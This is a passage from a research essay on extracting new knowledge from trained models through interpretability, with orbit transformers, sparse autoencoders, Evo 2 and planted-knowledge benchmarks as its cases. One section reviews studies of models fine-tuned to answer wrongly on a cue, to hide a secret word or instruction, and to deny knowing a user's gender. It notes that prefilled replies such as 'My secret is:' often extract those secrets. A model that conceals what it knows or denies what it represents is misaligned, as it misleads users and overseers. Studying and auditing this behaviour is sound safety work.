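Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed in how many different words each feature responded to. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single word and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract concepts. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

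The problem also seems to depend on the network and the data. In the smallest Pythia models, labels for trained networks scored better than labels for random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained networks clearly did better. So the result doesn't show that features of trained networks are illusions, but a biologist should still run her whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model and set aside any "discovery" that also turns up there.

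### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Even a pattern that a model learned in training may differ from the law that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets, because physicists already know the law that governs their motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, the model explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² above 0.9999).

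By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues built an inductive-bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one doesn't read activations. It works as follows:

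1. Researchers propose a world model, meaning a set of facts that should determine everything else. For orbits, these facts are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.

2. They create many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 sets of 100 examples, each with a different simple formula.

3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set and record its predictions for new inputs.

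4. They compare these predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

For example, suppose two sequences of moves in a board game lead to the same position, and researchers label positions 0 or 1 at random. If the network generalises from positions, it should give both sequences the same label, whichever labels it was trained on. It should also often give different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. The second check is necessary because a network that always answers 0 would pass the first.

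The orbit transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

They then fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of solar systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

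Some of the variation among the five formulas probably comes from the symbolic regression, so they don't show that the transformer contained five laws of gravity. Each formula was fitted to a different sample of 1,000 points from the same test data, and when predictions don't fit any simple formula, symbolic regression may settle on a different bad formula for each sample. The formulas also describe the network's predictions of force after fine-tuning, not whatever it originally used to predict orbits. The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning Newton's law in a form that it can apply to a new task.

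Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as its training task required.

The evidence about larger models is thinner. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions across five solar systems were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the full probe would have cost too much to run on these models. A model that can recite Newton's law may fail to recognise where it applies, so poor predictions on this test don't show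 that the law is missing. The results also don't show how later, more capable models would do.

Like a probe that reads activations, this method can only test a world model that researchers have already proposed.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which began as unrelated random vectors. It had to learn from examples that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stand for neighboring positions, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained vectors, R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents distances this inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

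They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Linear probes then gave these R² values:

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

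A simplified one-dimensional example shows why giving a network only two positions encourages it to learn forces. A planet that moves from 0.90 to 1.00 in one time step would reach 1.10 in the next if nothing pulled on it. If it only reaches 1.08, the force accounts for the missing 0.02. A network given just two positions has to work out this correction from where the planet is, whereas one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

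Planets do follow ellipses, as Kepler described before Newton explained why. So the network with the long view had learned a real regularity, which holds for a single planet around a star but wouldn't help with two stars pulling on the same planet. It also made more accurate predictions, so developers choosing on accuracy alone would have chosen the network with the less general law.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, had to know what to probe for. Their evidence also comes only from probes, so someone still has to test whether changing the force encoded in the two-position network's activations bends the planet's predicted path.

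### How many findings survive a second test

With planets, researchers had one law to look for, but a sparse autoencoder may give them thousands of candidate features, few of which correspond to anything new in the world. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are real. A test detects 80% of the real ones (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of the rest (its false-positive rate). It will pass 80 of the 100 real features and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so 80 of the 575 features that pass, or 14%, are real.

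A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first:

| Tests passed | Real features | False features | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Three | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The price is that each test also loses a fifth of the remaining real features. Almost half are gone after three.

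Independence matters more than the number of tests. Suppose 200 of the 495 false findings resemble the metal marker, and researchers run the second test on more X-rays from the same hospital. All 200 pass again, along with about 15 of the other 295. The 64 real features then make up 23% of the findings that pass, instead of 72%. A stricter statistical threshold wouldn't remove the false findings that resemble the marker, because the marker does predict pneumonia in that hospital. The second test needs images from a hospital with different practices.

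The result also depends heavily on what fraction of the candidates are real. If 10% were real instead of 1%, 64% of the findings from a single test would be real. Nobody knows this fraction for concepts that people have never seen, so researchers can't work out from the error rates alone how far to trust a discovery.

### Evolutionary distance in Evo 2

Biologists already have a family tree of bacteria, so they can check a finding about relatedness against it. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) uses this tree to test whether Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that predicts DNA letter by letter, has similar activations for closely related species.

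Goodfire took random stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 species and averaged the model's activations for each species. Comparing the same gene in every species would have introduced a confound, because close relatives would have had nearly identical DNA and any network would have given them similar activations. Goodfire then looked for a flat region of the activation space in which distances between species match those in the evolutionary tree. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.98 for the species used to find the region and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that Goodfire had left out.

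The comparison is good evidence that the activations contain information about relatedness, but Evo 2 may represent how often short combinations of letters occur in the DNA rather than relatedness itself. Related bacteria tend to use the letters of DNA in similar proportions and combinations, so people could read relatedness from these frequencies. Goodfire could predict the species' positions in the ten-dimensional region from the frequencies, with a correlation of about 0.9. A sharper test would use distantly related species whose DNA happens to have similar frequencies. If Evo 2 placed them close together, it would be tracking the frequencies.

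An untrained copy of Evo 2 would also be a useful control. A random network would probably preserve differences in letter frequencies, so it might reproduce part of the tree without having learned anything. To show that Evo 2 uses the pattern, researchers would have to shift one species' activations towards another's and check whether the predicted DNA changes to match.

An independent attempt to repeat the analysis found the same pattern in a much weaker form. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes four and a half days of work by two people on 2,458 species. Their flat region had a correlation of 0.50 with the tree even for the species used to find it, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. When they measured distance along the shortest path through neighbouring species, the correlation was 0.38, compared with Goodfire's 0.78. They suspect that the choice of species explains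 much of the difference, since theirs came from three blocks of data that may cover the tree unevenly. They used the same model as Goodfire, so their work tests Goodfire's analysis but not whether other models learn the pattern.

One of the data sets used to train Evo 2 contains taxonomic labels at intervals within the DNA. Some of the apparent evolutionary tree in the model could therefore come from biologists' classification. If so, its match with the known tree would be partly circular.

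*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models consistently fail to recover evolutionary relationships, although they are good at filling in missing parts of a sequence. These models read proteins instead of DNA, so this doesn't contradict the result for Evo 2. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that predicts sequences well has learned about evolution.

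### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

A discovery that is new to medicine has no reference tree to check it against. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, built a model called Pleiades that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to Goodfire, the company had to narrow down a huge number of signals the model might be using before it could test any in the laboratory and move towards regulatory approval.

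In early 2026, Goodfire reported that fragment lengths were an important signal. It tested this by training a simple model on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.78. Given a random patient with Alzheimer's and a random person without it, the simple model ranks the patient as more likely to have the disease 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Testing the fragment-length finding with a simple model is sensible because doctors could measure fragment lengths without Pleiades. The simple model's success doesn't prove that Pleiades relies on fragment lengths, but doctors wouldn't need to know how Pleiades works if the lengths really do change in Alzheimer's disease.

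However, a score of 0.78 can have other causes. Suppose (these numbers are invented, not Prima Mente's) that 80% of the patients' blood comes from clinic A and 80% of the healthy people's from clinic B. Clinic A leaves its samples standing longer, so blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. A test that detected only which clinic took the blood would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it detected nothing about Alzheimer's.

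Age could have a similar effect if the patients were older than the healthy group. Other illnesses could too. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, the fragments reflect processes such as how cells die and package their DNA, and many diseases affect these processes. Researchers already study fragment lengths as a sign of cancer. A convincing test would compare patients with healthy people of similar ages from the same clinics, then check the result in a second group from different clinics. It would also include people with other brain diseases.

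Goodfire calls its test of the marker's robustness a pilot study, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis until other groups test it on new patients. GEN reports that Prima Mente is expanding the model to other kinds of data and running longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Those studies could show whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear.

Even if the marker holds up, it links a familiar measurement to a familiar disease, so it is weak evidence that the same procedure would work for a concept doctors couldn't measure without the model.

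### When models agree

Testing a finding on new patients is expensive, so researchers may want to check it against other models first. Barez and colleagues list universality, the idea that different networks learn similar representations, as a core hypothesis of interpretability. If universality holds because those representations all reflect the same world, agreement between models should be evidence that the finding is true.

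Finding a pattern in several models is stronger evidence that it is true of the world if the models are unlikely to share the same mistake. Suppose a model contains a certain pattern 80% of the time if the pattern is true, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Finding the pattern in one model multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. Finding it in three models whose errors are independent multiplies them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. But if the three models learned from the same data and so always agree about the pattern, even when it is false, the second and third add no evidence, and the factor is still 4.

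Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, including transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, on the same Othello games. All five tended to treat different boards as alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves, because the networks had the same training task. An analyst who took this agreement as evidence about Othello might conclude that such boards are equivalent, although they can lead to quite different games.

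Language models have even more in common, because they learn largely from the same human writing. Several models trained on medical books from the era of miasma theory would probably all represent bad air as a cause of disease. Their agreement would be poor evidence that bad air causes disease, because it would reflect what the books said.

Agreement between models is more informative when they learned from different data. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, trained a model called GenomeOcean on DNA collected from environments around the world, and found a strong linear correspondence between its representations and Evo 2's. This makes it less likely that the shared structure is a quirk of either model or its data set, but it doesn't show that the structure is the evolutionary tree. Both models were trained on DNA, so both could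 represent its style. Comparing untrained copies of the two models would show how much of the match arises without training.

Comparing models trained on different kinds of measurement would be better still. If one model learned from protein sequences and another from laboratory measurements of heat resistance, a labelling error in the sequence database couldn't affect both. Disagreement between the models still wouldn't prove a pattern false. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same orbits, and one emphasised forces while the other emphasised ellipses, though both were real.

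## Testing extraction methods on models with planted knowledge

Researchers could tell that both orbit networks had learned something real because physicists already understand how planets move. When a method extracts something that nobody knew, researchers have no known answer to check it against.

Researchers can test an extraction method against known answers by planting knowledge in a model, applying the method, and comparing its output with what they planted. Enough of these trials would give the method's power and false-positive rate, which were invented numbers in the example of the 10,000 candidate features. Existing tests range from artificial activations that no network produced to full language models. As the tests become more realistic, researchers can be less certain what the model contains.

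### Artificial activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* starts with 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 of these directions in varying amounts, so the list of true features is complete and exact. The autoencoders also get a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, helpful settings that nobody would know for a real network.

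The score for a true feature f is its cosine similarity with the closest feature in the dictionary. This is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if f = (1, 0) and the dictionary contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the score is 0.8.

The earlier results from this test, in which most autoencoders found under a tenth of the features, came from a version where some features were much rarer than others. Autoencoders can also fail when every feature is equally common. In that version, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a score above 0.8, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The paper attributes the difference to TopK's strict limit on each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

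The true features in this test occur independently of each other, unlike those in real text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also tries SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with correlated features. TopK did best again. With 20 active features, its average score was 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so the same paper compares trained autoencoders with versions that have random parts. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well a single feature picks out a concept such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which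 language people speak in Paris.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels written by a language model were also nearly as accurate for the autoencoder whose directions stayed close to their random starting values (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts used by the model being studied.

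However, the random autoencoder that comes closest to the trained one can still learn a lot during training. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but this allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can raise a direction's similarity to its target from about 0.02 to 0.6. The versions with fully fixed parts are a cleaner comparison, and they do noticeably worse at editing. Across all the models, layers and random versions tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

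TopK's advantage on artificial data may not carry over to real models. The paper suggests it doesn't, because random versions of TopK also performed nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma. But if the Gemma tests can barely distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, they can't show which trained dictionary recovered more of the true features.

### Networks built from known programs

Artificial activations can test whether a method finds concepts, but not whether it finds the computation that connects them. To test that, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

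One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each token as 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. An interpretability method passes if it identifies these two steps.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition unless researchers add it afterwards. A method could do well on them and still fail on a network that learned from data.

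In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic networks by training them to follow a known program. During training, they swapped in activations from a different input, as in the test on the XOR network, and adjusted the network until its output matched what the program predicts.

This isn't enough, because parts with no role in the program can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the researchers assign the whole calculation to one part. If a second part adds x and a third subtracts it, the output is still right and replacing the assigned part still has the expected effect, but the network does more than the program does. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the activations of the unassigned parts during training and penalise any change in the output.

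InterpBench contains 86 small transformers made this way. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. A method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (estimates of how small changes would affect the output). Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits found by hand, were inconclusive about which of the two was better.

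This ranking shows how an answer sheet can be used to compare methods, but it may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, which could put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The answer sheet may also be slightly wrong, because setting parts outside the planted circuit to zero sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues didn't use the benchmark to test sparse autoencoders because each network performs only one task.

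Finding the right connections does not by itself recover the program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover whole programs from weights alone. They generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled each one with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

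Part of the difference between those two figures is harmless. In one case, the decompiler wrote "replace negative numbers with zero" where the original took the absolute value, but the input was a count, so it could never be negative. In other cases, two programs might reach the same answers by different methods, as the clock and pizza algorithms do. In a sample of the training data, about 60% of the programs behaved identically to at least one other program, although only about 5% had identical code.

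This experiment comes closer to microscope AI than the circuit benchmarks do because it produces a procedure that runs without the network. But the decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it reads, and it learned from half a million solved examples. Nobody has such examples for networks that learned from data. The recovered programs have 5 to 12 lines, yet Thurnherr and Riesen say a person can need several minutes to work out what one does.

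### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Language models contain far more than one small program, so researchers can't know everything inside them. But they can create a situation in which a model's answer differs from what it represents as true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 34 = 56 true and 12 + 34 = 46 false.

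Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. A probe could therefore learn to detect either one, much as the labels in the SmartVault fitted two different reporters. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned. To make the test harder, they also trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

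They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between a probe that learned Bob's mistakes and one that learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − AUROC for Bob) / (AUROC for Alice − AUROC for Bob)

Across 12 data sets and 96 fine-tuned models, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. The lower reference scored 0.53 and the upper one 0.87, and the method recovered 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

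The models therefore represented the correct answer while giving a wrong one, and simple probes could often find it. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead, so the choice of layer mattered. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer. This rule doesn't require knowing the right answers to Bob's questions, so people could use it in practice.

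Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. This is discouraging for microscope AI, because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

Quirky models also don't test for the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. People know the answers to all the questions used, so a probe that detected human opinion would score as well as one that detected the truth.

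### Models that keep a secret

A model can conceal what it has learned rather than give wrong answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Both prompting and methods that read the model's internals could reveal the word.

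*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by a larger team that includes the same researchers, adds two other kinds of model. One follows a coded instruction that it never reveals, and the other gives advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. The researchers gave the output of each extraction method to a smaller language model, the auditor, and measured how often it guessed the secret.

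The methods that read internals used sparse autoencoders or looked for words that the activations in a middle layer pointed towards. On ordinary conversations, both approaches helped the auditor in most settings. The same tools gave little or no help when applied to the original model, before it learned the secret. This control shows that the auditor wasn't simply guessing better because it had more text.

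When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods used only prompting. In one of them, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This kind of prompting succeeded over 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Methods that read the model's internals did less well, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret doesn't appear in the activations. Almost every method failed to extract the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

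*Split Personality Training* (2026) also uses the model's own words. It trains an additional persona inside the model to report what the model has represented, instead of training a separate decoder to read the activations.

These results favour prompting for someone who only wants the secret. They are less informative about microscope AI, which avoids relying on the model's answers. Prompting may also work less well for new discoveries, because the model here already has words for "gold" and "female" and has only been trained to conceal them. If a protein model has a concept that no language describes, completing the sentence "My secret is" won't reveal that concept.

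### What these tests leave out

The way a fact is planted may make it much easier to find than a natural one. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that read internals unrealistically effective on the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. But each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning at the end, and they warn that a secret that emerges over longer training may be spread more widely through the network.

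The researchers also gave the auditor strong hints. They told it either that there was a secret word or that the model knew the user's gender, which a random guess would get right half the time. A biologist examining a protein model has no such hints and doesn't know whether to look for a word, a number or a shape.

In nearly all these tests of language models, the answer is also something people can already name. A describer that had learned only human vocabulary could find "gold" every time and still call jadeite "jade". And the answer is usually a single fact, such as a secret word, so learning it doesn't let anyone predict untried cases the way learning a law would.

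Researchers choose familiar subjects because, as Mallen and colleagues explain, there is no ground truth to measure progress against if human experts can't answer the questions. But only the examiners need to know the answers, and a simulated world can supply answers that the people extracting them don't know.

### A world with an invented law

A closer test of microscope AI would begin with a law that has never appeared in any text. For example, suppose that particles move in a box, and each has a hidden quantity that starts at 0, rises by 1 with every collision, and halves every ten time steps. Two particles attract each other if their quantities differ by less than 1, and repel each other otherwise. A particle that has just had its first collision therefore repels one that has never collided. Ten steps later, its quantity has fallen to 0.5, and the two attract each other.

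The examiners train a network from scratch to predict the particles' positions, so the law isn't added late in training. The training data include neither the hidden quantity nor any description of it. A team that doesn't know the law then receives the network's weights and input format, and has a fixed time to write down how the world works.

Other teams do the same task with different material:

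| What the team receives | What it means if this team does as well as the one with the weights |
|---|---|
| The network's outputs, for any inputs the team chooses | Looking inside the network added nothing |
| The training data, but no network | Training the network added nothing |
| The weights of a network trained in a different world | The result came from guesswork |

The last group shouldn't know that it has the wrong network. An untrained copy would be another useful control, but a team might notice that it predicts badly.

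The examiners then take away the material, and people use each team's written account to predict the motion of new particles. A limit of two pages would stop a team from copying out the network's weights. Ideally, the people making the predictions wouldn't have been on the team, since this would also test whether others can learn from the account.

The score could again be the share of the network's advantage that survives, this time in the written account. If the average error is 10 for someone who assumes that particles move in straight lines, 2 for the network, and 4 for people using the account, the share is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75%. Some test cases should also differ from the training data, for example by having many more particles. An account that did well only on familiar cases might describe a regularity like Kepler's ellipses instead of the underlying law.

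If a team fails, the examiners need to know whether the network ever learned the law. The orbit transformer, for example, predicted planets' paths well without learning Newton's law. Because the examiners know the hidden quantity, they can train a probe to find it in the network, then change it and see whether the predicted paths change as the law requires. If both steps work and the team found nothing, the extraction method failed. If either step fails, the network may not have learned the law, or it may represent the law in a form the probe can't read.

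One world isn't enough to estimate how reliable a method is. If teams succeeded in 14 of 20 worlds with different laws, the observed success rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Nobody currently has even that rough an estimate for extracting an unknown law. Barez and colleagues mention calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, and this kind of test would also answer those calls.

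Researchers have already tried several parts of this test. Some trained networks on simulated solar systems, but they used Newton's law and knew what to look for. Thurnherr and Riesen used a trained decompiler, rather than a team of people, to recover programs from weights alone. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had to solve new positions themselves, and the secret-keeping study compared its models with the originals. No published test seems to combine an invented law, a team that doesn't know it, and a rival team that has only the data.

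The rival team with the data may be the hardest to beat. In a simple world, it could probably find the law by symbolic regression, without a network. In a very complicated one, the team with the weights might fail too. The examiners would therefore have to test increasingly complicated worlds and look for a range where the team with the weights succeeds and the team with the data fails. If there were no such range, microscope AI would offer no advantage over ordinary science in worlds of this kind.

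## Extracting knowledge from frontier models with known reliability

A method that recovered an invented law from a small network would still have to work on the largest models. So far, the methods that work on recent frontier models return single words or short descriptions, while those that recover a whole algorithm work only on very small networks.

| Method | Leading published example | What researchers read |
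|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude Opus 4.6 | One activation at a time, described in words |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Words that an activation promotes |
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Features of one layer |
| Attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prediction at a time |
| Parameter decomposition, one matrix | Qwen-3-8B | Pieces of a single weight matrix |
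| Parameter decomposition, whole model | A model with 67 million parameters | Pieces of every layer |
| Conversion to code | Tiny recurrent networks | The whole algorithm |

Models also change faster than researchers publish analyses of their internals. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the experiments of Mechanist, the automated research system they presented in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a dictionary, an attribution graph or a parameter decomposition for either model, and outsiders can't make one without the weights.

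### What larger models cost to read

Parameter decomposition has reached larger models one matrix at a time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed a single weight matrix in each of three language models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. They also tie each piece to a feature in the activations. To test whether the pieces had recognisable meanings, they gave a language model five texts, four on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for pieces from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 20%, no better than guessing, for pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

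The new method also no longer requires the network's output to stay the same when any unneeded pieces are deleted, because Cao and colleagues found that such objectives had mixed or negative effects. They confirmed selected pieces by editing the weights, but pieces that are easy to label may still not be the parts that the network's computation divides into.

Each of these decompositions took 2 billion tokens. Qwen-3-8B has 36 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, so decomposing all 252 separately would take about 500 billion tokens, although sharing work between runs could reduce that total. For comparison, OpenAI's dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 took 40 billion.

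Human time may be the tighter limit. Analyzing one circuit takes a researcher a day in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which are unusually readable. At that rate, 10,000 circuits would take one researcher 40 years. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images, but it still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

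More compute and staff wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers can't reduce a question like what a superhuman model has learned about materials to a template with one missing word.

### Olah's curve

Olah expected one part of this problem to become easier as models improved. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a graph he used in 2019 to show how interpretability might change with a model's capability. The curve starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. It then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises until about human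 level. Beyond that point it falls again because the concepts, though still precise, are no longer ones that people have.

The evidence since then is patchy, partly because researchers lack a good way to measure the vertical axis. The accuracy of automatic labels is an obvious measure, but the labels often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones, so a rise in scores with model size would prove little.

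A model also can't always be placed at a single point on the horizontal axis, because it can be far above human level at one thing and far below it at another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a study in which a model 1% the size of GPT-3 beat people at predicting the next token. It also cites research from 2023 in which leading multimodal models struggled to learn the causal properties of new objects, which four-year-olds do easily. A model with such uneven abilities could be past the peak of the curve for some concepts and still short of it for others.

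Unfamiliar methods can also appear long before human level, as they did in the small transformer that learned modular addition.

Four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts, which suggests that people can learn at least some concepts beyond the peak. This doesn't show what fraction people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded most of the candidate concepts.

The Jacobian lens gives some support for the rising part of the curve. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly show what the model is about to output. So a model released six years after Olah's conjecture has recognisable concepts in about half of its layers. But the lens would give the same readings if the model also used many concepts that we have no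 words for.

A better test would apply one method to models of increasing size from the same family and measure how well people learn to predict each feature on new cases. If people did worse on the largest models while the features still had clear effects on the output, that would be the decline Olah predicted.

Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 post, thinks the decline may occur only because the human overseer is unaided. If the overseer were "amplified", meaning helped by AI assistants, he finds it plausible that interpretability would keep improving or level off at a high level. He gives no experimental evidence for this. For microscope AI, the assistants would also have to explain what they understood to people. They might do this by breaking an alien concept into many small steps that people can follow, but a longer explanation has more chances for error.

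### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose an explanation has 20 steps, and researchers have a 95% chance of reading each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that they read all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance of reading them all correctly, they would need a chance of about 99.5% at each step.

A single mistake can ruin the conclusion of a chain in which each step depends on the one before, but an error in one of several separate facts doesn't affect the others. If a hospital extracts 20 disease markers with 95% accuracy, about 19 will be right, and the wrong one will lead to little more than a failed laboratory test.

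The 36% figure assumes that mistakes are independent. If the method failed completely on certain subjects, and all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of chains, the other 95% would be right. If every chain contained exactly one mistake, none would be right. Accuracy at each step is 95% in both cases, so researchers have to test a method on whole chains as well as on single steps.

Checking intermediate results helps a great deal. Imagine a perfect check that researchers can apply after any step. If it fails, they reread everything since the last successful check. The average number of steps they have to read depends on how often they check:

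| When researchers check | Average number of steps read |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 56 |
| After every five steps | 26 |
| After every step | 21 |

Real checks miss some mistakes. If a check after every step catches 80% of wrong readings and never rejects a right one, and a fresh reading is again right 95% of the time, the chance of a correct chain rises from 36% to 81%. But a fresh reading may repeat the mistake. If it always did, researchers would get stuck somewhere in 56% of chains, which is much better than being wrong without knowing it, and 81% of the chains they finished would still be right.

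Researchers can intervene on the network to check that it uses a particular reasoning step, then take measurements to check that the step is true. For example, if a protein model predicts that a mutation stops a protein from binding to a drug by making the protein rigid, a laboratory can measure the rigidity before testing the binding.

Checking against the truth is hardest where microscope AI would be most valuable, because nobody can directly measure a property that only the model represents. If ten consecutive steps involved such properties, researchers would have a 60% chance of reading all ten correctly, and they could test only the final result.

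### Agents that run the experiments

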